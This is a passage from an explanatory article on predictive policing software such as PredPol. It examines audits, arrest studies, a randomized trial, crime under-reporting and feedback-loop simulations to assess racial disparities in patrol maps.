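Removing race from the inputs also does little to hide it, because location is a strong clue to race. Suppose someone guessed the race of residents in the example city from their cells alone, choosing "Black" for everyone in the east and "White" for everyone in the west. The guess would be wrong for 20 percent of Black residents and 5 percent of White residents, an average error of 12.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) proves a general link between the lowest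 possible average error and the total variation distance. For residents and cells, the lowest error is (1 − D)/2, so race is easier to guess in a more segregated city. Location cannot be removed as well, because the software's purpose is to pick locations.

Real models are imperfect and may use inputs other than past crime, so removing inputs correlated with race could in principle change the map. Einarsson and colleagues tried this with ResourceRouter, whose maker, SoundThinking, employs two of the five researchers. The model used about 150 inputs to forecast crime in cells 250 meters on a side. The researchers measured how strongly each input correlated with race and how much it contributed to the forecast. They removed the inputs that scored too high on a combination of the two, retrained the model and repeated the process. They most often removed the poverty rate, the share of rented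 homes and the median household income.

In all four cities the researchers tested, the model remained about as accurate when they removed one input. They attribute this to the other inputs supplying much of the same information. But they acknowledge that the model may have stayed accurate because it was still sending patrols to the same places, with the same racial disparity. Their accuracy figures can't rule this out because they measure how well the model ranks cells, not who lives in them.

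A department that wants to equalize exposure has to give the software information about race. Mohler and colleagues did this in their adjusted model, which used census counts of Black, Hispanic and White residents to calculate each group's exposure and penalized differences between the groups.

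## What predictions and arrests look like in real cities

Nobody knows the true amount of crime in each cell of a real city, so a racial disparity is easier to measure than to explain. The main evidence comes from an audit of PredPol's predictions, a study of arrests in six cities, and a randomized trial in Los Angeles.

### The PredPol audit

In 2021 The Markup and the technology news site Gizmodo published the first independent audit of predictions that PredPol had delivered to police across the country. Earlier studies had either simulated the software's predictions, as in Oakland and Indianapolis, or come from researchers with ties to the company, as in the Los Angeles trial. The journalists got the data because PredPol had mistakenly left files open without a password, and a page on the Los Angeles police website linked to them. The files held 7.8 million predictions for 70 customers,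 including one forecasting oil theft in Venezuela. The audit covered 5.9 million predictions from 2018 to 2021, for the 38 American city and county agencies with at least six months of usable data.

The Markup counted the predictions in each census block group. It then compared the block groups in the top and bottom 5 percent with the jurisdiction as a whole.

| Group | Jurisdictions where its share was higher in the most-targeted block groups | Jurisdictions where its share was higher in the least-targeted block groups |
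|---|---|---|
| Black | 25 of 38 | 6 of 38 |
| Latino | 21 of 38 | 7 of 38 |
| White | 8 of 38 | 28 of 38 |

In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most-targeted block groups had a larger Black or Latino share than the jurisdiction as a whole. The separate counts suggest that a jurisdiction qualified if either share was higher. If so, this headline result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because about 28 jurisdictions would qualify if each share were decided by a coin toss. The result for White residents is more convincing, because 38 coin tosses would almost never produce as few as eight heads.

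On average, the Black share of residents was 28 percent higher in the most-targeted block groups than in the whole jurisdiction, and the Latino share was 16 percent higher. The White share was 17 percent lower. If these are relative changes, the most-targeted block groups in a city that is 20 percent Black would be about 26 percent Black.

Predictions were far more uneven in some places. In Jacksonville, Texas, at least 83 percent of Black residents and 23 percent of White residents lived in block groups that received more than 7,500 predictions each in about two years. The gap in exposure cannot exceed the dissimilarity index (D) measured with the same block groups, so a gap of about 60 percentage points means that Jacksonville's D must be around 0.6 or higher.

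For each jurisdiction, The Markup also calculated Spearman correlations between the number of predictions in a block group and each racial or ethnic group's share of its residents. The correlation is 1 if ranking the block groups by either measure gives the same order, 0 if the two rankings are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The median correlations were 0.16 for Black residents, 0.14 for Latino residents, −0.07 for Asian residents and −0.26 for White residents.

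These correlations are weak. Squaring 0.16 gives about 0.03, so in the median jurisdiction the ranking by Black share accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in the ranking by predictions. The correlation with households earning less than $45,000 a year was 0.27, about as strong as the one for White residents. The audit looked at race and income separately, so it doesn't show whether race would still matter among equally poor block groups.

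The correlations varied a lot between jurisdictions. The Markup suggested that the software may reflect existing police practices, or that some jurisdictions may be much more segregated than others. The second explanation is plausible, given the limit that D sets, but these correlations test it poorly because they use ranks, which ignore the size of differences. If one block group is 10 percent Black, the next one up gets the same rank whether it is 11 or 90 percent Black. A better test would check whether the gap in exposure is larger in jurisdictions where D is higher.

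### Inside the block groups

The audit's block groups averaged 28 blocks, while a PredPol box covers about one block, so the residents of a box may differ from those of the block group around it. To check, The Markup used block-level figures from the 2010 census, the latest available at the time. It limited this analysis to 135 block groups, about 2 percent of the total, whose racial makeup had changed little by 2018.

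In 89 of the 135 block groups, the block with the most predictions had a higher Black or Latino percentage than the median block. This was also true in 36 of the 46 majority-White block groups. In one mostly White block group in Northridge, Los Angeles, every prediction fell on a block where almost all the residents were Latino. The main analysis would have counted those predictions as falling on a White area. The sample is small and consists of unusually stable places, but it suggests that block-group figures can hide part of the disparity.

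Neighborhood demographics can misrepresent who is affected by predictions for places where nobody lives. Ten jurisdictions in the audit did not follow the general pattern by race and income. In one of them, Farmers Branch, Texas, many predictions fell on shopping center parking lots and sports fields in affluent White neighborhoods. The audit counted these predictions toward the nearby residents, although officers patrolling a parking lot mostly meet shoppers.

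In 22 jurisdictions, more than three-quarters of the public housing sites were in block groups with more predictions than the median. At the Sweet Union Apartments in Jacksonville, PredPol's software predicted assault 3,276 times in 614 days. Police made 31 arrests there in that time, only four of them for assault or domestic violence. PredPol said Jacksonville had set up too many shifts, which produced repeat predictions. Arrest counts also leave out assaults that led to no arrest, so the comparison casts doubt on the predictions but doesn't prove them wrong.

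### Whether the predictions matched crime

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told The Markup that the software had no information about residents' race or income. He said areas got more boxes because people there reported more crime. MacDonald also called the data erroneous, partly because they included test reports that the company had generated after some departments stopped using the software. The Markup had already removed predictions from outside the dates when each department used the software.

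The journalist Jesse Singal (2022) made a similar objection in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims (Unlocked)*. He argued that an accurate program would predict more crime in poorer and Blacker neighborhoods because those neighborhoods have more crime. The reporters wrote in their news article about the audit that they had not tried to determine how accurately PredPol predicted crime patterns. Singal thought they had skipped the check that could have undercut their story.

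Singal also argued that differences in reporting are too small to explain the disparity. In national survey data for 2006 to 2010, White victims reported 46 percent of violent crimes to police and Black victims reported 54 percent. If both groups suffered the same number of violent crimes, police would learn of about 17 percent more crimes against Black victims than against White victims. But in 2008 Black people were more than twice as likely as White people to be victims of a completed violent crime. This is a good reason to doubt that reporting alone explains the maps. It doesn't show that the maps were accurate, because national figures don't describe particular neighborhoods in the 38 jurisdictions, and PredPol often forecast property crime.

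The published methodology explains why the audit did not assess accuracy. Patrols may deter the predicted crimes, so a fair check requires records of when officers visited each box, and almost every department refused to provide them. Portage, Michigan, supplied two days of records. Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied more, but they showed so few visits that The Markup at first suspected they were incomplete.

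This reason better explains why The Markup didn't check individual predictions than why it didn't compare predictions with crime. It could have compared each neighborhood's share of predictions with its share of reported crime wherever a department released crime reports. Patrols would distort that comparison only if they prevented a great deal of crime, and they probably don't. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of program evaluations, reports that PredPol-style patrols in Los Angeles reduced crime by 7.4 percent. If one neighborhood had three times as much crime as another, a reduction of that size would leave most of the difference.

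The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023) re-examined Plainfield after officials there said they had rarely, if ever, used the software to direct patrols. Officers had visited the predicted box during only 129 of 23,760 predictions, so deterrence could hardly have affected the results. Fewer than one in 200 predictions came true. Of the 336 reported crimes of the predicted types, 34, or about 10 percent, were preceded by a matching prediction, which The Markup judged slightly better than picking locations at random.

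That judgment is too harsh for robbery and aggravated assault. The software issued about 19 predictions of these crimes a day, and about ten were in force at a time. Ten boxes cover about 2 percent of Plainfield, a city of about six square miles, even at the enlarged 600-foot size that The Markup used. Yet 20 of the 139 robberies and aggravated assaults, or 14 percent, happened in a matching box during the right shift, about seven times what randomly placed boxes would catch. For burglary, the boxes covered almost 4 percent of the city and caught 8 of 116, or 7 percent, which could be luck.

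Comparing the software with randomly placed boxes is a weak test. A fairer test would compare it with a list of the blocks that had the most crime the previous year. The Plainfield analysis also does not settle the argument about race, because it did not compare accuracy between neighborhoods of different racial makeup.

Many departments may not have acted on the predictions. The police department in West Springfield, Massachusetts, told The Markup that it never gave the predictions to individual officers. Among the 11 departments that provided arrest data, arrest rates in predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had made a prediction that day. In all 11 jurisdictions, the most-targeted block groups had more arrests per resident than the jurisdiction as a whole. The software seems to have marked places where police were already making many arrests, with little effect on the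 number of arrests there on a given day.

### Where the gap in arrest rates comes from

Police arrest people in hot spots whether or not they use forecasting software. *Where Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Policing Come From* (Neil and MacDonald, 2022) covers arrests in New York, Los Angeles, Chicago, Washington, Tucson and Colorado Springs from 2014 to 2019 (2016 to 2019 in Colorado Springs). It compares Black people, Hispanic people and a third group that combines White people with everyone else.

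About 5 percent of block groups typically accounted for about 40 percent of a racial group's arrests. The share ranged from 26.5 percent for the White and other group in Tucson to 52.2 percent for Black people in Los Angeles. If arrests had been distributed at random among block groups, the share would have been only slightly above 5 percent. In most of the cities, block groups that were in the top 5 percent for arrests in 2014 were still, on average, in the top 10 percent five years later.

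Arrests were about as concentrated for White people as for Black people. The racial gap came from the number of arrests, which was much higher for Black people relative to their population. To see where in a city this gap arises, write it as a sum over block groups:

gap = Σ (xᵢ/B − yᵢ/W)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the numbers of Black and White people police arrest in block group i, and B and W are the city's total Black and White populations. Because B and W are citywide totals, the block groups' contributions add up to the whole gap.

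In New York, Neil and MacDonald estimated 51 arrests per 100 Black residents over the six years and 11 per 100 White and other residents, a gap of 40. Leaving out arrests in the 5 percent of block groups with the most reported crime lowered the rates to 30 and 7 and the gap to 23. Those block groups therefore accounted for 17 of the 40 arrests in the gap, or about 43 percent.

| City | Black arrests per 100 residents | White and other arrests per 100 residents | Gap | Gap without the top 5% by crime | Share of gap from the top 5% |
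|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 51 | 11 | 40 | 23 | 43% |
| Los Angeles | 50 | 10 | 40 | 24 | 40% |
| Colorado Springs | 34 | 10 | 24 | 15 | 38% |
| Chicago | 18 | 3 | 15 | 10 | 33% |
| Tucson | 102 | 21 | 81 | 64 | 21% |
| Washington | 46 | 4 | 42 | 34 | 19% |

Neil and MacDonald put the typical share at about 30 percent. The rates count arrests, not people, so one person arrested five times adds five. They also include arrests of visitors, which partly explains how Tucson could have more than 100 arrests per 100 Black residents.

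Excluding the highest-crime places barely changes the ratio between the groups' arrest rates, which falls from about 4.6 to 4.3 in New York and stays at about 6 in Chicago. Hot spots account for a large part of the gap in arrests per resident because so many arrests happen there, but Black residents have much higher arrest rates elsewhere too. Neil and MacDonald conclude that changing arrest practices in most of a city would do little to reduce the overall gap. That is true of the gap in arrests per resident, but ending arrests only in the hot spots would leave the ratio about the same.

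### Crime and enforcement in the same places

Dividing the gap among places doesn't show why police made the arrests. Suppose police arrested 60 Black people in each of two block groups. In the first, residents reported 300 robberies and assaults, and officers arrested a suspect in one case out of five. In the second, residents reported 50 such crimes, and most of the arrests came from searches that turned up drugs. Both block groups contribute the same amount to the citywide gap, although the arrests mostly reflect crime in the first and enforcement in the second.

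Ranking places by recorded crime helps only in part. Police often record a drug offense because they made an arrest, so heavy enforcement can push a block group into the top 5 percent. Neil and MacDonald therefore repeated the analysis using only serious crimes with a direct victim, which the public usually reports. The pattern was similar, though the highest-crime places accounted for slightly less of the gap. Drug enforcement probably did not create the overlap between crime and arrests, but the analysis doesn't show whether police make more arrests for minor offenses in places with a lot of serious crime.

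Neil and MacDonald also argue that the stable concentration of arrests is hard to reconcile with theories based on officers' implicit bias, because such bias should operate everywhere. But a bias that is the same everywhere would produce this pattern. If officers throughout a city arrested Black people 20 percent more often than they should, most of the extra arrests would happen where officers already made most of their arrests.

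Stops are even more concentrated than arrests, at least in New York. Weisburd, Telep and Lawton, cited by Neil and MacDonald, found that 5 percent of the city's street segments accounted for about 80 percent of the stops police made on street segments in 2009 and 2010. About half of the city's crime falls on a similar share of segments. If these were the same segments, they had about four times as many stops per crime as the rest of the city, and the mismatch was larger if they were different.

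The mismatch shows that patrols can be much more concentrated than crime. Residents of those streets would have seen far more stops than the streets' share of crime would suggest. This does not prove that enforcement was unfair, because police may have been responding mainly to robbery, which is more concentrated than crime as a whole.

### The Los Angeles trial

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, used arrest records from the randomized trial in Los Angeles to test whether a forecasting program changes whom police arrest. They disclose that two of them co-founded PredPol and were directors of the company.

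Each day, a random draw determined whether officers in three police divisions received a map made by the software or one made by a human analyst, and officers did not know which they had. Between November 2011 and January 2013, the comparison covered 249 days with the software's map and 261 with the analyst's. Both conditions involved the same officers and neighborhoods, so any difference in arrests should come from the map or from chance.

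The table shows Black people's share of all arrests of Black, Latino and White people, with total arrests in parentheses. The software totals for North Hollywood are adjusted for its smaller number of software days.

| Division | Whole division, analyst | Whole division, software | Inside boxes, analyst | Inside boxes, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 12% (1,016) | 11% (1,092) | 6% (33) | 15% (61) |
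| North Hollywood | 15% (1,614) | 15% (1,531) | 26% (34) | 26% (57) |
| Southwest | 66% (2,840) | 67% (2,702) | 70% (102) | 76% (208) |

Brantingham and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between analyst days and software days, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. The division-wide test was very unlikely to detect a difference, because few arrests happened inside the boxes. In Southwest, the share was only 4 percent on analyst days and 8 percent on software days, so even a big change in the racial mix of those arrests would barely change the mix for the whole division.

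The test inside the boxes is more relevant, but it covers few arrests. In Southwest, the Black share of arrests rose by about 6 percentage points, though the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 4-point fall to a 17-point rise. The trial rules out a drastic change in the racial mix of arrests, but not a moderate one.

Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled with the software's map, while arrests across each division stayed about the same or fell slightly. Across the three divisions, arrests of Black people in the boxes rose from 82 to 182, and arrests of White people rose from 20 to 32.

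Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the software's better choice of high-crime boxes. Arrests per reported crime were about the same with either map in two of the divisions, and lower with the software's map in Foothill. But the crime counts behind these ratios seem too high for twenty boxes. The count for Southwest's software boxes is 1,937 over 117 days, or about 17 a day, when all of Los Angeles recorded about 490 a day. The counts probably include crimes from days when the boxes were not on the map. If so, the ratios compare arrests with a place's usual level of crime, not with the crimes that occurred while officers were using the map.

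Even an equal result under both maps would not rule out a racial disparity in arrests. Suppose Black people are 30 percent of a division's residents and 60 percent of the people police arrest, whichever map officers use. The trial would find no difference between the maps, but arrests would show a large disparity under both. The analysts used much the same crime records as the software and sent officers into the same segregated city. Neil and MacDonald's figures show about five times as many arrests per Black resident as per White or other resident in Los Angeles in the years after the trial.

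Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot show whether the arrests themselves were biased, and they had no data on stops that ended without an arrest. Those stops matter in Los Angeles, where LAist's *LAPD keeps stopping Black Angelenos at higher rates* (2026) reports that police often let the people they stop go without a ticket or an arrest. The software in the trial forecast only property crimes, and Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be warranted if a department uses the same method for offenses where officers have more discretion. Some departments in The Markup's audit did so, including Piscataway, New Jersey, which received nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions.

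### What a decisive audit would need

None of these studies had all the data needed to find out how much of a disparity comes from crime. An audit would need, for the same small cells, the predictions, a measure of crime that doesn't depend on police records, the time officers spent in each cell, and the race of its residents.

| Study | Predictions | Independent measure of crime | Patrol records | Residents' race |
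|---|---|---|---|---|
| PredPol audit | Yes | No | Almost none | Yes, mostly by block group |
| Plainfield follow-up | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Neil and MacDonald | No | No | No | Yes, by block group |
| Los Angeles trial | Yes | No | Yes, for the boxes | No, only the race of people arrested |

With all four, an auditor could divide a disparity into parts. Suppose the software flags cells that contain the homes of 30 percent of a city's Black residents and 10 percent of its White residents, a gap of 20 percentage points. The auditor then uses the independent measure of crime to draw a second map with the same number of cells, and these contain the homes of 24 percent of Black residents and 12 percent of White residents. Of the 20 points, 12 would come from where crime happens and 8 from errors in the police records or the model. If patrol records showed that officers actually spent their time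 in cells containing the homes of 33 percent of Black residents and 9 percent of White residents, the officers' choices would have added 4 more points.

Patrol records would have to cover the whole city, including cells the software did not flag, and show how long officers stayed, because counting every visit equally would hide differences in duration. According to The Markup, the Los Angeles Police Commission's inspector general found that officers' logs showed less than a minute at most predicted locations and more than an hour at some.

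The independent measure of crime is the hardest to get. A 500-foot cell might contain 100 homes and have two burglaries a year, so a survey would have to reach nearly every household to count them. But an auditor doesn't need an exact count for each cell and could instead interview residents in a sample of flagged and unflagged cells in Black neighborhoods and another in White neighborhoods. If residents of unflagged cells in White neighborhoods had suffered as much crime as residents of flagged cells in Black neighborhoods, the software would be sending patrols to the wrong places.

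## When recorded crime misstates where crime happens

A crime map can also be racially uneven because the records behind it misstate where crime happens. On this account, the map shows more crime in Black neighborhoods because police know about a larger share of the crime there, whether or not more crime happens there. Kristian Lum and William Isaac argued in *To predict and serve?* (2016) that software trained on police records is "predicting future policing, not future crime."

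A burglary enters the records only if police learn of it and an officer writes it up as a burglary. Victims in some places may report less often, officers find more crime where they patrol more, and officers may classify similar events differently. Low reporting makes a neighborhood's predicted crime too low, heavy patrols can make it too high, and inconsistent classification can shift it either way.

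### Crimes that victims don't report

Victims and witnesses report about 80 percent of the crimes known to police, and officers at the scene report about 6 percent, according to research cited in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). The US government's annual victim survey also covers crimes that nobody reported. Police learned of 48 percent of the violent crimes and 30 percent of the property crimes that people described in the survey for 2024 (Tapp and Coen, 2025, *Criminal Victimization, 2024*).

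Crimes missing from police records can change the ranking of cells only if the proportion missing differs between places. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) studied such differences by simulating crime in Bogotá, Colombia, in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. The city's chamber of commerce had surveyed about 10,000 residents of 19 districts on crime in the first half of 2014. Depending on the district, 5 to 18 percent had been victims of a crime, and 13 to 33 percent of those victims had told the police.

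The district of Usaquén had the highest share of victims (18 percent) and the lowest reporting rate (13 percent), so about 23 of every 1,000 residents reported a crime. In Kennedy, another district, 13 percent of residents were victims and 28 percent of victims reported the crime, so about 36 of every 1,000 residents did. Police records would therefore make Kennedy look more dangerous, although its residents were less likely to be victims.

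Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime at these rates and trained a model like PredPol's on either all the crimes or only the reported ones. Each day the model flagged 50 one-square-kilometer cells as hot spots. When trained on all the crimes, it flagged about the right number in each district. With only reported crimes, it flagged on average 20 percent of the true number in Usaquén and 126 percent in Kennedy. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where reporting was low, needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model would flag it. A simple moving average of past crime had the same problem, so the cause was the data and not PredPol's method.

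The errors did not follow wealth, since reporting was low both in Usaquén, one of Bogotá's richest districts, and in Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums. The researchers had no data on the race of the people surveyed.

They also tried to correct the predictions by dividing them by each district's reporting rate. The model then flagged about the right number of cells in many districts, but often the wrong ones. The correction raises the predictions for every cell in a district by the same factor, so it cannot identify the cells where the unreported crimes happened.

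Some of the variation between districts may be due to chance. If the survey divided its respondents evenly, Kennedy's reporting rate is based on about 70 victims and could easily be off by 10 percentage points. The survey also recorded where victims lived, not where the crimes happened.

### Reporting by Black and White victims

In the older survey figures that Singal cited, Black victims in the United States reported violent crime more often than White victims. In Tapp and Coen's newer figures, police learned of 56 percent of violent crimes against Black victims and 42 percent of those against White victims in 2023. The 2024 figures were 51 and 48 percent, a difference that could be due to chance because the 2024 estimates used only half of the usual sample. Older research that Akpinar and colleagues review found that assaults were reported most often when both victim and offender were Black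 (44 percent, compared with 25 to 33 percent for other combinations).

If Black and White neighborhoods had equal amounts of violence, the 2023 reporting rates would make recorded violence about 33 percent higher in Black neighborhoods, and the 2024 rates would make it about 6 percent higher. Both gaps are far smaller than the fivefold difference in murder and robbery that Peterson and Krivo found. Reporting alone could create a fivefold difference only if police learned of no more than one in five crimes in White neighborhoods. A small error can still matter for cells near the cutoff, where a few extra reports determine which ones appear on the map.

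Other evidence suggests that police records undercount crime in some minority neighborhoods. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study of Milwaukee, where residents of Black neighborhoods reported far less crime after news broke of police violence against an unarmed Black man. They also cite research finding that victims of simple assault report less often in disadvantaged neighborhoods, although this was not true of robbery or aggravated assault.

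Metropolitan areas with more immigrants have lower crime reporting rates, but this probably explains little of the low recorded violence in Latino neighborhoods. Police learned of 48 percent of violent crimes against Hispanic victims in both 2023 and 2024, which is close to the national average.

### Crimes that police find by looking

Drug possession usually has no victim to call the police, so records of it depend heavily on where officers search. Lum and Isaac used Oakland, California, to show how this can affect a crime forecast. They created a synthetic population, a computer-generated list of residents that matched the city's demographics, and used a national health survey to estimate how many people in each area used illegal drugs.

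By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. Drug arrests clustered in West Oakland and along International Boulevard, where most residents were non-White and had low incomes. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police department's drug records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the White rate, even though estimated drug use was about the same in every group.

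People do not always use drugs where they live, so home addresses may be a poor guide to where drug crime happens. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or at social events. About 65 percent of the records were for possession. The rest were for offenses such as dealing, which may really be concentrated on certain streets. But dealing would have to be extremely concentrated to explain a 200-fold difference in arrests.

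PredPol said it did not use drug offenses, although some of its customers received drug-related predictions. Lum replied that drug crime was a useful test because a health survey offered an independent comparison, and that any algorithm would reproduce errors in its data. Lum is right, but drug crime is also close to the worst case for distortion in police records, so the Oakland result does not show that a burglary map, based mostly on calls from victims, would be as distorted.

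### What officers write down

After someone reports a crime, an officer decides whether to record it and how to classify it. If a thief snatches a phone from someone's hand, one officer may record it as a robbery and another as a theft, and a map of robberies would include it only if it was recorded as a robbery.

The 2024 paper on under-reporting describes how whether police record a crime can depend on who reports it. In its Kensington example, police tended to accept crime reports from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes. Akpinar and colleagues mention documented cases of police discouraging victims from filing complaints to keep serious crime figures down. Both practices would make crime in the affected neighborhoods look lower than it is.

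Semsar and colleagues report that Brantingham, a co-founder of PredPol, tested how much misclassification it takes to affect the model. He removed between 2 and 20 percent of the crimes from a dataset, as if officers had downgraded them, and separately added the same percentages. Removing crimes noticeably changed the model's parameters only when the bias was substantial, but adding 10 percent was enough to change them noticeably.

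The map can change even when the parameters are stable. If officers in one neighborhood downgraded a tenth of its burglaries, the citywide parameters might barely change, but cells there that were just above the cutoff could drop off the map.

### Which offenses are easiest to distort

The table lists offenses roughly in order of how easily their records can be distorted, from least to most. The percentages are from Tapp and Coen, and the last two columns reflect how police usually learn of each offense.

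| Offense | Share police learned of, 2023 and 2024 | Effect of extra patrols on the count | Room for officers to classify it differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | Nearly all | Very small | Very small |
| Car theft | 72%, 75% | Small | Small |
| Aggravated assault | 57%, 69% | Small | Moderate |
| Robbery | 42%, 73% | Small | Moderate |
| Burglary | 42%, 41% | Small | Moderate |
| Other theft | 25%, 25% | Small | Moderate |
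| Simple assault | 41%, 40% | Moderate | Large |
| Drug possession | No victim to survey | Very large | Large |

The victim survey leaves out homicide because it relies on interviews with victims, but few killings escape police attention. Survey estimates can also be unsteady. The robbery figure rose from 42 to 73 percent in one year, and although the rise was statistically significant, a real change of that size would be surprising.

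The column on patrols is the most relevant to feedback loops. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), which reports on a Pittsburgh trial, warns that drug arrests and other data on victimless crimes can create feedback loops because police have more discretion over whether to enforce those laws.

### How a feedback loop grows

An error in the records can grow if predictions affect what police record next. Lum and Isaac tested this by adding 20 percent to the recorded drug crime in every cell that PredPol's algorithm targeted, then using the larger numbers for later forecasts. The algorithm's predictions for targeted cells rose further and further above those for other cells. The test shows how this feedback can work, but it doesn't measure how strong the effect would be in practice, because the 20 percent increase was an assumption.

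*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes the feedback loop using an urn of colored balls. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in one neighborhood and black balls for crimes recorded in another. Each day the department draws a ball at random, sends an officer to the neighborhood it stands for and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same color.

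Suppose both neighborhoods have the same amount of crime and the urn starts with one ball of each color. In the long run, the share of red balls is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The department might end up sending 80 percent of its patrols to a neighborhood with half the crime. A chance early lead for one color becomes permanent because officers rarely visit the other neighborhood to find out that it has just as much crime.

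Ensign and colleagues proved that if an officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to one neighborhood and 11 percent of visits to the other, the second neighborhood's share of patrols eventually approaches 100 percent.

In an invented example, officers find a crime on 50 percent of patrols in Hilltop and 40 percent in Riverside, so Hilltop has 56 percent of the crime. The department splits its 100 weekly patrols evenly in the first week, then divides them in proportion to the crimes officers found in each area the week before.

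| Week | Patrols in Hilltop | Patrols in Riverside | Crimes found in Hilltop | Crimes found in Riverside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 20 |
| 2 | 56 | 44 | 28 | 18 |
| 3 | 61 | 39 | 30 | 16 |
| 4 | 66 | 34 | 33 | 14 |

The patrol split is right in week 2, but then it overshoots because Hilltop's count reflects extra patrols as well as extra crime. By week 11, Hilltop gets 90 percent of the patrols.

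The loop is this fast only because the department uses only the past week's records. In the basic urn model, every record counts forever, so new finds change the mix more and more slowly. Suppose the model starts with a large, evenly divided set of records, and police find crime on 10 percent of visits to the first neighborhood and 11 percent of visits to the second. The second neighborhood would need about 31 billion times its original number of records to get 90 percent of the patrols, so a shift that the model predicts will happen eventually may never happen in practice. PredPol used a year of records in Los Angeles, which puts it between these extremes.

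The department could fix the problem by dividing the number of crimes found in each neighborhood by the number of patrols sent there. In week 3, that gives about 50 percent for Hilltop (30 out of 61) and about 40 percent for Riverside (16 out of 39), which are the correct rates. Ensign and colleagues suggest a similar correction, in which the department ignores some of the discovered crimes at random. If police go to a neighborhood 90 percent of the time, the department ignores 90 percent of the crimes officers discover there.

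### When residents' reports dampen the loop

Calls from residents weaken the feedback loop because people can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby. Suppose residents report 50 crimes a week in Hilltop and 40 in Riverside, and the department gives each report the same weight as a crime found by an officer. Hilltop's share of patrols then settles at 58 percent, slightly above its 56 percent share of crime. If crimes found by officers made up only about 7 percent of the records, close to the 6 percent that officers at the scene contribute, the gap between the two shares would be less than half a percentage point.

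Feedback is a serious danger for a map of drug crime but probably a minor one for a map of burglary. In the Los Angeles trial, arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when police used the software's map, but an arrest doesn't create a new burglary report for the software to use.

Ensign and colleagues found a larger problem for Oakland drug crime when they compared the area with the most recorded drug incidents, 609, with a randomly chosen area that had 7. Based on estimated drug use, the first area should have received 61 percent of the patrols. When the urn model used only crimes that officers found, nearly all patrols went there. Giving equal weight to residents' reports reduced the error but did not remove it. Even this result assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in both areas. If they don't, using their reports can prevent a runaway feedback loop but still leave patrols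 wrongly divided between the areas.

The urn model divides patrols in proportion to recorded crime, whereas PredPol's software flags only the cells with the highest predicted crime. Semsar and colleagues describe a study by Chapman and colleagues that ran PredPol's algorithm on randomly scattered crimes, with police sent to the ten highest-ranked areas. Clear hot spots appeared after 48 days, but none formed when the researchers removed the feedback. Semsar and colleagues note that some concentration was inevitable because only ten areas could receive police.

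Patrols that prevent crime can lower recorded crime. If officers deter burglaries in a flagged cell, fewer victims there will call the police. Akpinar and colleagues note that the software might then move patrols away from a place where they are preventing crime.

### The Baltimore simulation

Semsar and colleagues compared feedback in PredPol's model with feedback in ordinary hot spot mapping, using Baltimore's crime records. They represented hot spot mapping with two kernel density maps, one based on the past month's crimes and the other on a year's. The simulation ran for 300 days from January 1, 2019, in eight settings that combined three choices:

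- 40 or 400 officers
- all crimes or only aggravated assaults
- crimes that officers detected, with or without crimes that residents reported

Each day, the software assigned officers to neighborhoods, and the simulation calculated which of that day's actual crimes they detected. Those crimes, along with any that residents reported, became part of the data for the next day's forecast.

PredPol detected the largest average share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest racial gaps in most settings and spread officers most evenly across neighborhoods in six. The one-month map spread them least evenly in all eight.

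PredPol's advantage tended to shrink over time. The table shows the number of settings in which each kind of inequality grew over the 300 days.

| Growing inequality | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of police across neighborhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in police share | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Inequality also grew fastest under PredPol on most measures. The exception was the racial gap in police share, which changed fastest under the one-month map in five settings. By the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate method in six settings. Over a longer period, it might also have overtaken PredPol on average.

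When PredPol used all crimes, the neighborhoods that most often had a larger share of police than of crime were mostly White, including Mount Vernon and Canton. When it used only aggravated assaults, these neighborhoods were Downtown and several Black neighborhoods, such as Sandtown-Winchester. A racial gap sometimes shrank because patrols were shifting from one group's neighborhoods toward the other's. If that shift had continued past equality, the gap would have grown again in the opposite direction.

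Accurate settings included both small and large racial gaps, so accuracy revealed little about racial fairness. Settings with more even policing across individual neighborhoods tended to be more accurate, which may be partly because spreading officers out can increase detection in the simulation. Each officer has a 50 percent chance of detecting each crime in the neighborhood, so on average one officer detects 50 percent of crimes, two detect 75 percent and three detect 87.5 percent. A second officer therefore adds less than the first, and would often detect more crime in a neighborhood with no officer.

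The same assumption probably makes the feedback much too strong. Real officers come across only a small fraction of crimes themselves. In the four settings without residents' reports, a neighborhood with no officers adds nothing to the records, however much crime it has.

The other assumptions limit what the simulation can show about race. Semsar and colleagues treated Baltimore's recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened, so any bias in the records counts as the truth. In the settings with residents' reports, every crime had the same 40 percent chance of being reported, whatever the offense or neighborhood. They also assumed that patrols do not deter crime. The results are useful for comparing the three methods under the same conditions, but not for forecasting who would get more police in Baltimore.

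### Unequal enforcement in richer and poorer areas

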